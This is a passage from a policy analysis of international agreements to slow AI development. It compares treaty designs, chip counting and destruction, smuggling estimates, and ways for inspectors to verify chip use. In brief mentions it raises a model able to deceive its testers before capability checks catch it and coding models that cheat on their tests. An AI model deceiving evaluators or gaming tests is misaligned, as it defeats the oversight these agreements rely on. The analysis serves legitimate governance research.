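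The deal would still allow many uses of AI. Companies could keep running the models they already have, including those behind services like ChatGPT. They could train small models freely and medium-sized ones with approval. The technical body could also allow larger training runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations. If inspectors couldn't confirm what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

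The permission to run existing models assumes that those models cannot do much AI research. In August 2025, the draft said it was not obvious that any model could. According to the draft, once a developer has trained such a model, the parties must control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive inspection. Kokotajlo's April 2026 forecast puts the Automated Coder in mid-2028. If he is right, governments that sign a deal after that could not simply leave existing models running, and the draft would lose much of its simplicity.

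Scher and colleagues, who want to stop the development of more capable AI for decades, also considered destroying the chips. They see an advantage in it, because a government that broke the agreement would first have to rebuild its chip industry, which might take a decade or more. If the chips still existed, it might build superintelligence before others could stop it. But they chose monitoring, because inspectors could track the chips and check their use, and the extra time was not clearly worth losing everything the chips can do.

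The agreement has no end date and should last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. The draft suggests several conditions for lifting it, including a years-long record of solved problems in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) and broad agreement that the field's methods would work on superintelligence. According to the draft, a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. The draft considers governments unlikely to sign soon, and proposes starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement.

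### Plan A: a ceiling that rises while compute grows

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The parties start with much the same chip controls as in MIRI's draft, but they use the controls to build more compute and train stronger models.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote part of the scenario, describes how the two governments get control of the chips, beginning with new supply. They order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and both countries send auditors to check that the companies comply. The blogger calls this easy because all of the companies are in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. That seems too confident about Taiwan, which MIRI's team treats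 as a complication.

Next, the governments look for the chips that already exist. Most are in huge data centres, and they can trace the rest through sales records. The project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of them. They then move the chips to licensed data centres, which the plan calls "whitesites", where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work. The monitoring technology would still take one or two years to develop.

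Until auditors can inspect the data centres, neither side can know whether the other is training a stronger model. The parties would therefore probably need an interim rule, and a general halt to new training runs would be the easiest to define.

From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train new models inside the monitored data centres. The models must stay under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Companies can sell the models, and people everywhere can use them. Around the middle of the decade, the parties hold the ceiling at roughly the level of the best human experts. They then use millions or billions of copies of these models to work on alignment and other problems.

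As 80,000 Hours describes Plan A, each government would supervise only the companies in its own country, and every party could check on the others. The plan has no equivalent of MIRI's list of approved techniques with two inspectors who must both agree. Foreign governments would therefore have less direct power over a company's daily work, which would probably make the deal easier to accept. A regulator would also have more room to be lenient with its own country's companies.

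#### Measuring the ceiling

A ceiling on capability needs a test, and the parties could argue about that test much as they could about the trigger for destroying chips. But a mistake would do less harm, because the parties can later allow a harmless model they stopped by error, while they can't restore a destroyed chip. The ceiling also takes effect in many small steps, so a country would not lose most of its computing power over a single disputed measurement.

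Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The parties could therefore discover that a model exceeds the capability ceiling only after it exists, when the mistake is harder to correct and the model may already be able to deceive its testers. A FLOP limit avoids this by stopping the training run beforehand, but it will also stop some harmless models, and the right limit changes as algorithms improve. The parties could combine a capability ceiling on what companies may release with a FLOP limit on how far each new run may go beyond the last.

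#### More compute, slower algorithms

Under Plan A, the parties deliberately expand computing power while heavily limiting progress in algorithms. A member of the project explains in *Additional research for Plan A* that this is because a secret AI project can use algorithms that others discover, but not their chips. If AI improves mainly because the monitored data centres grow, a secret project with a fixed number of chips falls behind. The parties limit progress in algorithms partly by letting each other see all AI research and agreeing on what to ban, which *Total research transparency would be nice* describes as the heart of the plan.

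Plan A limits what models can do and where the chips are, but it does not cap the world's computing power. Within those limits, the parties build chips as fast as they consider safe. In the scenario, which is openly hopeful, people receive a "citizen's dividend" tied to compute. According to Astral Codex Ten, it rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035 as the production of compute expands.

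The deal is shorter than MIRI's partly because its designers don't trust agreements to last. The blogger cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which ended in 2026 after tensions over Ukraine, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. Another reason is that some chips could stay hidden. The project calculates that a secret effort with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms would also gradually allow dangerous models to be trained on hardware too small to track. An unchanged deal would face all three risks over fifty years, so the parties should get what they need from it within a decade or two.

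The 2040 date is flexible. The blogger says superintelligence follows so soon in the scenario for the sake of the story. He would wait until 2100 if AI systems that people had good reason to trust advised it.

The starting date matters more. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before the Automated Coder. *Additional research for Plan A*, written by a project member, favors an earlier start, because secret projects become much more worrying once AI does a large share of the research. A few hidden chips are more useful if they can run capable AI researchers from the first day.

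### Restricting supply and leaving algorithms alone

The Lightcone team member's "Plan A*" keeps many of Plan A's rules but takes the opposite approach to compute and algorithms. He expects research on algorithms to continue much more slowly, because researchers would have fewer chips for their experiments.

Whether this could gain the 15 to 30 years he hopes for depends almost entirely on how much the shortage slows research. As a rough calculation, suppose compute grows 2.5-fold a year and better algorithms make each operation three times as useful, so effective computing power grows 7.5-fold a year. If the supply of new chips stops but algorithms improve as before, effective computing power still triples each year. Progress that would have taken ten years then takes about eighteen. If superintelligence was only two years away, the delay would be less than two years.

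Now suppose that most research on algorithms depends on growing compute. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement puts that share at about 90%, without explaining the figure. If a freeze eliminated all of that research, the rest would take about eighteen years to make one year of progress at today's rate. The hope of 15 to 30 years is reasonable on that assumption, but far too optimistic on the previous one. The truth is probably in between, since researchers can test many ideas on small models, but the benefits of some methods only show up on large ones.

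The variant is clearly easier to enforce. *Additional research for Plan A* describes a similar version that limits capabilities mainly by restricting compute, and judges it more enforceable than the project's own plan. The post adds that such a version would answer Davidson's objection to building up compute during a pause.

It would also make a sudden discovery less dangerous. Another commenter on the announcement notes that under Plan A the world holds back progress on algorithms while its computing power grows. If somebody finds an easy improvement that others have missed, there are vast numbers of chips to run it on. The same discovery would have less effect if there were few chips and no artificial delay in algorithms.

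But a limit on supply gets weaker as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now would take less than 2×10^21 in ten years. Sixteen H100s could do that in little more than a day, and MIRI's draft doesn't require owners to declare a cluster that small. Slower research would delay this, perhaps by decades, but the governments would eventually have to restrict research or count much smaller clusters.

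### Three comprehensive deals compared

The three designs differ as follows. The entries for Plan A* are less exact because its proponent has only sketched it in a comment.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Plan A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Size of training runs, plus certain research | Capability of models, with a ceiling that rises | Supply of compute |
| Permitted uses | Running existing models, small training runs, larger approved runs, specialised AI | Training new models up to the ceiling, selling their services, safety research | Probably much as in Plan A, with far less compute |
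| Growth of compute | No fixed limit, but the two leading governments may hold it to a modest expansion | Fast and deliberate | Very slow |
| Research on algorithms | Banned or monitored if it advances general AI | Open to all parties and heavily restrained | Continues, with fewer chips for experiments |
| Intended length | Until superintelligence is safe to build, potentially decades | About ten years from 2030, longer if necessary | 15 to 30 years in many cases, on its proponent's guess |

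All three count as comprehensive because governments know where the chips are and people can still use them for approved work. The three differ on whether more chips would make the world safer.

Much of the disagreement comes from different views about hidden chips. Scher and colleagues think the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. The AI Futures Project thinks the share matters too, because a secret project has to compete with the open ones. There were an estimated 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If governments missed 1.5% of them, about 330,000 would be hidden. At half their peak speed, these could perform 10^24 FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft allows for a training run, in less than an hour. If the monitored stock then grew tenfold, the hidden share would fall to about 0.15%, but the hidden chips could still train the same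 model.

Stronger AI in the monitored data centres protects the parties only if it helps them detect a secret project or defend against what that project builds. A lead over the secret project is worth a great deal if the main danger is that one country gains a military advantage over the other, but much less if a single misaligned superintelligence anywhere would be fatal, as MIRI's team believes.

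They also disagree about using AI to solve alignment. Plan A needs a large stock of chips in the 2030s because each chip can run AI researchers, whose work is the main reason for the delay. The parties would keep these systems in guarded data centres until they had better grounds to trust them. Scher and colleagues call reliance on automated alignment research an irresponsible gamble, because early human-level systems might not be able to solve the problem quickly and people might not be able to control them. Their draft is meant to halt progress before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, a level of capability well below Plan A's ceiling in the mid-2030s.

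Greenblatt's judgement that a comprehensive deal is probably better therefore covers agreements with opposite effects on the world's computing power. The world under Plan A* would be more like one where chips were destroyed and factories closed than like the world under Plan A. All three designs need inspections and declared data centres, so negotiators could agree on those without choosing between the designs. But they would have to decide fairly early what the chip factories should do. Under Plan A, the chips added each year could speed up a race if the deal failed, which is why the plan pairs growth with mutually assured compute destruction. Plan A* would leave less computing power each year for safety research and the economy, and a chip industry that had shrunk for a decade would take years to rebuild.

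## Counting the chips and confirming their destruction

Greenblatt's claim that a destruction deal is easy to verify holds only if inspectors can confirm that a party has destroyed the chips it hands over and know how many it had to begin with. A party that destroys 90% of an understated total keeps more chips than it agreed to. Arms control offers good precedents for confirming destruction, but the starting count is much less certain, and deeper cuts require a more accurate count.

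### How inspectors confirmed the destruction of missiles

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to the text and official history in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, each side first gave the other a list of its missiles and launchers, with their numbers, locations and technical characteristics. Inspectors then had to visit the listed sites and check the numbers within 90 days of the treaty taking effect.

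Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a country had to give 30 days' notice of which missiles it would destroy and where. Just before the destruction began, an inspector from the other side recorded the type and number of the items, and could ask to see inside the launch canisters. If the crew burned a rocket stage, the inspector had to watch until the burning was complete. Officials from both countries then confirmed the result in writing. By May 1991 the two sides had eliminated 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

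START, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, used much the same procedure. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination* describes an additional step that would suit chips well, in which inspectors read a mobile missile's unique identifier before a crew destroyed it. The inspectors also watched the destruction and signed a report, but their government decided at home whether the other side had complied.

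Both treaties let owners keep valuable parts. Under the INF Treaty, they could remove the warhead and guidance system before a missile reached the destruction site, and under START they could salvage any part that the rules didn't name. START also banned reattaching the pieces cut from a launcher. The negotiators added that ban because the Soviets had done welding on their SS-23 missile launchers after completing the INF procedure on them.

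### What carries over to chips

An inspector can read the serial numbers of chips and servers and compare them with the manufacturer's sales records. But a serial number doesn't prove that a chip is genuine. An owner could put a new chip's label on an old or broken one, hand that over and keep the new one. Inspectors would therefore have to time some of the chips on a standard calculation before they were crushed.

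Inspectors wouldn't need to test many chips. If 1% of the chips in a large batch are fakes, a random sample of 300 will contain at least one of them about 95% of the time, whether the batch holds 10,000 chips or a million. The inspectors would have to choose the sample themselves. A few fakes would also do little harm. If an owner hands over 90% of its stock and 1% of those chips are fake, it keeps an extra 0.9% of its stock.

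The treaty would need to list the parts to destroy. An AI chip usually comes in one package with stacks of fast memory, and Huawei's output depends heavily on whether it can buy such memory abroad. If owners could salvage any part the treaty didn't list, someone would probably try to recover the memory, so crushing whole circuit boards would be safer. Power supplies and cooling equipment matter less. The trained models would survive in any case, much as the warheads did under the INF Treaty.

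The biggest difference is quantity. INF crews destroyed about two and a half missiles a day. If the United States held 80% of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents, a 90% cut would cover about 16 million. Suppose they were all H100s in servers of eight, and one crushing line could destroy a server a minute. A hundred lines working day and night would finish in two weeks. That is a big industrial job, but it doesn't look especially difficult.

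Secrecy should also cause less trouble than it did with missiles. Soviet negotiators resisted taking missiles out of their canisters, so START allowed inspectors to look in through maintenance hatches instead. Many companies own identical Nvidia chips, so an inspector who examines one learns little about its owner's work. Greenblatt seems right that the destruction itself is easy to check.

Inspectors can count the declared chips and confirm their destruction without error, yet still miss chips the owner never declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires countries to declare their chemical weapons and let international inspectors verify the destruction. Syria joined in 2013, and the inspectors confirmed that it had destroyed the chemicals it declared. But in April 2017 the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the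 United Nations and the convention's inspectorate held the Syrian government responsible.

### Can governments count to within 5%?

In the discussion under his post, Greenblatt expects that each side's intelligence agencies could easily estimate the other's stock of chips to within 5%, which he considers enough for a minimal version of the deal. He doesn't expect anyone to actively hide chips until fairly late, so ordinary business records should exist for most of them. Governments could improve the estimates by trying to prove their own chip counts during the negotiations.

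A commenter found this plausible, even likely, but hard to be confident about. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip production by Bloomberg and the research firm SemiAnalysis differ by 50%. The commenter doubted that either country's intelligence agencies would do better than independent researchers in the next few years. China might also have good reason to distrust American chip makers' production records, and the United States might distrust Chinese ones, particularly if there was little time to check them.

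Huawei makes so few of the world's AI chips that this disagreement barely affects the world total. But the treaty needs a separate total for China. Suppose Huawei's chips make up 20% of the Chinese stock under the lower estimate. A Huawei estimate 50% higher would raise the Chinese total by 10%, twice Greenblatt's margin.

Bookkeeping errors can be just as large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April Epoch AI found it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category for other owners. The mistake had added about a million H100-equivalents, or around 5%, to the total. Correcting it brought the total for owners into line with Epoch AI's separate total for sales, so it helps to count the same chips in two ways.

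### What a wrong count leaves behind

Suppose a party hides a share *h* of its true stock and destroys a share *f* of the chips that inspectors have counted. It keeps the rest of the counted chips and all of the hidden ones:

Share left = (1 − *f*)(1 − *h*) + *h*

This equals (1 − *f*) + *fh*, so the party keeps *fh* more than it agreed to. The table shows how much of its true stock would remain.

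| Agreed cut | Nothing hidden | 1.5% hidden | 5% hidden | One third hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50.75% | 52.5% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 11.35% | 14.5% | 40% |
| 99% | 1% | 2.5% | 5.95% | 34% |

The commenter under Greenblatt's post used a rougher version of this calculation to argue that deeper cuts require more confidence in the count. If a party hides 5% of its chips, a 50% cut leaves it with 5% more than intended, a 90% cut with 45% more, and a 99% cut with about six times the intended amount. If the excess must stay within 10% of the intended remainder, inspectors could miss 10% of the stock before a 50% cut, but only about 1.1% before a 90% cut.

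Greenblatt's margin is therefore good enough for destroying half the chips, but poor for the deeper cuts that would slow AI research most. Under the AI Futures Project's relation between compute and research speed, a 90% cut would slow research by a factor of 5, but by only 3.9 if 5% of the chips were hidden and 1.9 if a third were. These figures assume that a covert project could use its chips as productively as an open one, which may well be false.

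The same percentage error also leaves far more compute uncounted in the United States than in China. On the AI Futures Project's split, a 90% cut should leave the United States with 8 units of compute and China with 0.8. If China hides 5% of its compute, it keeps 1.16 units. If the United States hides 5%, it keeps 11.6, and the extra 3.6 units are more than four times what China should have left. China therefore has good reason to want an accurate count too.

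An estimate can also be too high. If American analysts believe China has 5% more chips than it does, China can't hand over the difference, and it would struggle to prove those chips don't exist.

### Smuggling and the Chinese total

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have supplied many of the chips China could not buy legally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the amount smuggled through 2025 in two ways.

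For the first estimate, the researchers collected indictments and press investigations about chips that went missing from legal supply chains in 2024 and 2025. The cases added up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine tenths came from two cases, one involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and the other involving chips bought by Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The researchers lowered the total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. They thought journalists and authorities had most likely detected about a quarter of the smuggled chips, but considered anything from 10% to 80% possible. (A footnote gives the upper end as 60%.) The resulting median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

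They also estimated how many vendors sell smuggled chips in China and how many chips each one sells. For 2024, they assumed there were between 38 and 150 vendors, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. After adding chips that buyers import without a vendor, they got a median estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Combining both methods gave an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

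Other estimates are similar. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is 169,000. Epoch AI's vendor calculation borrows heavily from earlier work by CNAS researchers, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Nobody has a good way to measure how much smuggling goes undetected.

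If 660,000 H100-equivalents are about a third of China's compute, China has roughly 2 million in total. Epoch AI's range for smuggling implies that the total could be almost 20% lower or almost 50% higher. Public evidence on China is therefore far too imprecise to meet Greenblatt's 5% figure, although intelligence agencies may know more.

#### Smuggled does not mean uncounted

Smuggled chips come from ordinary factories and appear in the manufacturer's sales figures, so the world total can include them even if nobody knows who has them now. Epoch AI added an estimate of smuggled Nvidia chips to its figures on chip owners on 30 April 2026. The 40% in the table applies only if China declares none of its smuggled chips and the United States accepts that declaration, which it would have little reason to do.

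The Megaspeed case shows how an audit could reveal that chips are missing even when nobody has located them. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, though the discrepancy doesn't prove that they went to China.

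The Chinese government could probably find many of the smuggled chips if it wanted to. Selling them is legal in China, and CNAS researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Owners have more to fear from the United States, which can prosecute their suppliers and restrict future sales. A deal would probably need an amnesty for any chip that China declares, because declaring smuggled chips could otherwise expose their owners and suppliers to these penalties.

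### Could governments trace 98.5% of the chips?

The AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips is much more optimistic. Astral Codex Ten concludes from it that the United States could be confident of monitoring at least 98.5% of China's chips. That doesn't follow if the estimate refers to all the world's chips. If the missing 1.5%, about 330,000 H100-equivalents, were all in China, they would make up about a sixth of the Chinese stock, and a 90% cut to the rest would leave China with a quarter of its compute instead of a tenth.

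The estimate also depends on China's cooperation. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips is twice the 330,000 chips that the AI Futures Project expects governments to miss, so China would have to help find at least half of the smuggled chips. The AI Futures Project's estimate is easier to believe for the United States, where a few large companies own most of the chips and keep detailed accounts.

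New chips are easier to track than old ones. Plan A would license buyers and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, require them to get permission before reselling. According to the same post, the Trump administration has already introduced some similar rules. Since January 2026, these have required chip makers to check the identity of their customers and their customers' customers, and to have an outside laboratory test each chip's performance.

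Checks at the point of sale are not enough. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that screening a buyer before export helps confirm who the buyer is but can't show what happens to the chips later. CNAS proposes that owners notify the government whenever a controlled chip changes hands abroad, and that software on the chip let owners prove the chip is not in China.

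Registration would improve the count quickly because the stock of chips is growing fast. If the stock doubles every nine months and governments register every new chip from the start of 2027, the older, unregistered chips will be only a quarter of the stock by mid-2028. Governments that wait to start registration until AI reaches the trigger will have to trace most of the chips from old invoices.

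The chip count could reasonably leave out phones and laptops. Plan A estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten, that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which would be very hard to do in secret. That might change if production of consumer devices roughly doubled.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Satellite images can reveal large data centres that a party has not declared. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts usually start with a news report or permit that gives a rough location. They then look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the area and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

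The analysts can also estimate a site's size from the cooling units on and around the buildings. They use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the equipment gives off, and from that they calculate its power use and the likely number of chips. For a Google building in Omaha, their estimate of cooling capacity almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. Their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which is accurate enough to expose a large undeclared site but much too rough to count chips to within 5%.

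Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. A government should be able to cover more, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, and has to rely mainly on public sources.

Smaller sites are much harder to find. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI's analysts warn that data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. By their figures for server and cooling power, a 100-megawatt site could hold about 60,000 H100s. The 330,000 missing chips would fit into six such sites, or fewer with newer chips.

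The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* casts doubt on using satellite images to find sites without knowing roughly where to look. Even a very large data centre may look like any other industrial building, and a smaller one can occupy an existing office or factory. Ordinary images don't show the chips inside, and clouds can block the view. Satellite images are better for checking an owner's claims about a known site. In April 2025 the company Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, but an image from that month showed unfinished foundations.

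A working data centre also uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat. Permits and utility records can reveal the electricity use, and thermal satellites may be able to detect the heat. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, which the Federation's researcher expects to be sharp enough for data centres. But a government could keep its utility records secret and build beside a factory that already uses a lot of power.

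None of these methods would detect chips in storage. A party to a destruction deal could put its undeclared chips in an ordinary warehouse, where they would use no power and give off no heat, and install them after the inspectors had left. Sales records would then be the best evidence that the chips existed. Public estimates are also limited, because Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that they rely heavily on the part of industry research that firms share publicly. Governments could compare the complete records that Choussat and Khoja want from chip makers with those of the companies that supply memory and other components. A chip maker helping its own government cheat could falsify its sales records, but its foreign suppliers would still know what they had sold it.

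### The comprehensive deal needs the same count

A comprehensive deal has the same problem, because inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for verifying what chips are used for, objected that monitoring known data centres isn't enough if a government and its companies can build others that the other side doesn't know about. The author agreed that the problem was very important and had to be solved first, but left it outside the scope of the design.

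Nuclear inspectors also start from a count. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that countries declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and that inspectors regularly check these declarations with measurements and on-site surveillance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar approach for AI chips, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. The parties could start immediately if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in.

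A deep cull requires a more accurate count than a cap does. If a party hides 5% of its chips under a cap, they make up 5% of its compute. After a 90% cull, the same chips make up about a third of what it has left. Inspectors also have years to find hidden chips under a comprehensive deal, whereas under the simplest destruction deal they leave once the chips are crushed. According to the U.S. State Department, the INF Treaty instead provided for ten more years of inspections after the three-year elimination period, and let each side watch the gates of one of the other's missile factories for up to 13 years.

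## Checking what the remaining chips are used for

A comprehensive deal requires inspectors to count the chips and then, for as long as the deal lasts, to monitor what the remaining ones are doing. How hard this is depends mostly on what the deal forbids. Inspectors can check some limits without knowing what a chip is running, but to check others they must judge why a researcher ran an experiment.

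### Four claims to confirm

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the job into parts. They adapted a scheme of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that a country's nuclear declarations are both correct and complete. Each owner of a large cluster would first declare, in confidence, which chips it has and what it ran on them. Inspectors would then have to confirm four claims:

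- The declared work is accurate, meaning that the developer really produced the model or output in the way it reported.
- The declared work complies with the rules. For example, a model passed a required safety test before its release.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- No large undeclared clusters exist.

A destruction deal also depends on every cluster being declared. The other three claims matter only if the deal restricts how people use their chips. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on the computing power each party owns requires only declarations of ownership and a search for undeclared clusters, because what the chips run doesn't matter. A deal that froze each country's stock of chips would therefore be almost as easy to verify as one that destroyed part of it, although inspectors would have to keep coming back.

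Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips reports that it used 20,000 of them in March to train a model for medical diagnosis. Inspectors could re-run parts of the training to confirm the report, and test the finished model to see whether it can do anything the deal forbids. They would still need evidence that the 20,000 chips did nothing else that month, and an account of what the other 80,000 did.

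A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest of these checks. If three of the checks each had a 90% chance of catching a violation and the fourth had a 40% chance, the deal as a whole would have about a 40% chance of catching that government. Rules on how chips are used therefore give inspectors more work and add places where verification can fail.

Baker and colleagues designed the scheme in their RAND paper for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. For example, 2,000 H100s running for two months at half their peak speed would perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the largest training run that MIRI's draft allows. Methods that work at that scale may miss smaller projects that still exceed MIRI's limits.

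### Six sources of evidence

The paper describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle help confirm all four claims. The layers are largely independent, so a party that evaded one might still be caught by another. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one would detect it is 87.5%.

The most revealing evidence would come from security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could keep a signed record of the code and data that produced each model. Confidential Computing lets an inspector run an agreed test on a model without seeing the model itself. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have all built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, but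 Baker and colleagues doubt that present versions would withstand a determined government. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, by the paper's figures. The world now has far more chips than that. The United States would also have to trust Huawei's security features, and China would have to trust Nvidia's.

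A network tap is a separate device that records the data passing between servers, or between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors can compare this traffic with what the declared work should have produced. Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps can be fitted to any existing AI data centre. But Baker and colleagues warn that recording all traffic between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips.

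*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler arrangement, with one recording point where the data centre connects to the outside. Inspectors would store time-stamped fingerprints of all the traffic. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. If inspectors later asked about a particular day, the operator would have to produce declared work that matched the stored fingerprints. A match would be evidence that the declarations are accurate and that the site did no undeclared work, but it would not help inspectors find other sites.

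The third layer is sensors that measure power draw, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors would use the readings to estimate how much work the chips did and check whether the declared jobs account for nearly all of it. They cannot tell from the readings whether the declarations are true, so they would also re-run random pieces of the declared work on computers they trust.

Checking work by re-running it has been difficult because the same model can give slightly different numbers when it repeats a calculation. AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends partly on how many requests a chip is handling together. A dishonest operator could therefore blame rounding for a mismatch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a fix for inference, in which the operator records a single whole number at each step, the number of requests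 the chip handled together. The inspector can then reproduce the output exactly. An earlier method of getting consistent results reduced the amount of work the chips could do by about 20%, whereas keeping this record has almost no effect on it.

Sensors are too imprecise to enforce some limits. If inspectors could account for OpenAI's end-2025 fleet of 1.74 million H100-equivalents to within 5%, as many as 87,000 H100-equivalents could still be unaccounted for. At half their peak speed, these would take more than two months to repeat the training of Grok 4, but only about three hours to perform 10^24 FLOP. Sensors of that accuracy might be adequate for an agreement on the largest models, but they would be of little use for enforcing MIRI's limit.

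The remaining three layers rely on people. In a whistleblower programme, inspectors would regularly meet employees in private, show them some of what their employer had declared and ask whether it was true. Inspectors could also interview employees, who might contradict one another even if they did not mean to reveal anything. National intelligence agencies could look for violations without the other side's cooperation, as they already do. All three methods have precedents and could start quickly, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. A violation involving a few loyal people is much harder to detect than one involving hundreds.

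Building a leading model currently involves hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know what a company is doing. This would weaken evidence from insiders, which is the easiest kind to collect today, at about the time governments most wanted it.

### When one job has several purposes

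Researchers have already used sensors to distinguish training from inference accurately. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. They also tested four ways of disguising training as inference. In three of the four cases, the software detected at least 99% of the training, even when they had not prepared it for that disguise.

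This is a good result for one chip in a laboratory. If an inspector took a single reading from each of 10,000 chips at 97% accuracy, about 300 results would be wrong, so inspectors would need repeated readings and other evidence before accusing anyone. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines a stricter test of whether a chip's electric current matches the specific work its owner declared. The paper argues that this is harder to evade because the signal has to resemble one specific job rather than just look unlike training. However, inspectors would first need a trustworthy recording of each declared kind of work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) calls it an open question how closely such sensors can limit computing by an operator trying to evade them.

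Even a perfect sensor would identify only the kind of calculation. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI models, the developer has a model attempt a task and adjusts it according to how well the attempts went. Making the attempts is inference, so a sensor would correctly report "inference" even though the output was being used to train the model. Inspectors would have to find out how the output was used by examining the developer's code or the record of data leaving the servers.

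#### Safety research that makes a model more capable

Choussat and Khoja suggest a practical rule for safety research. A slowdown agreement could permit further training that improves a specific safety measure, such as a model's resistance to users who try to make it break its rules, as long as the model's general abilities do not rise much. Inspectors could test the model before and after the training. This should work reasonably well for a narrow change like teaching a model to refuse more requests about weapons.

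Inspection works less well when the safety improvement is also a commercial one. A coding model that stops cheating on its tests is both safer and a better programmer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers, had its roots in safety research and became a standard step in making chatbots useful. An inspector who had read every document in that project could have correctly described it as either safety or capability research.

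More access does not settle such cases, because the rule itself is unclear. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which studies how inspectors could enforce the research restrictions in MIRI's draft, takes no position on which research a treaty should restrict. Baker and colleagues also leave writing good rules to others. The parties could agree on a list of permitted projects in advance, so that inspectors only had to confirm that each project was listed and followed its description. The negotiators would then have to make the hard judgements and revise the list as the research changed.

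#### Services for customers who do AI research

Customers can use a commercial AI service to do AI research. For example, a start-up could pay for access to a model and have it write and test training software. The provider would be selling an ordinary service and might not know which of its customers work on AI.

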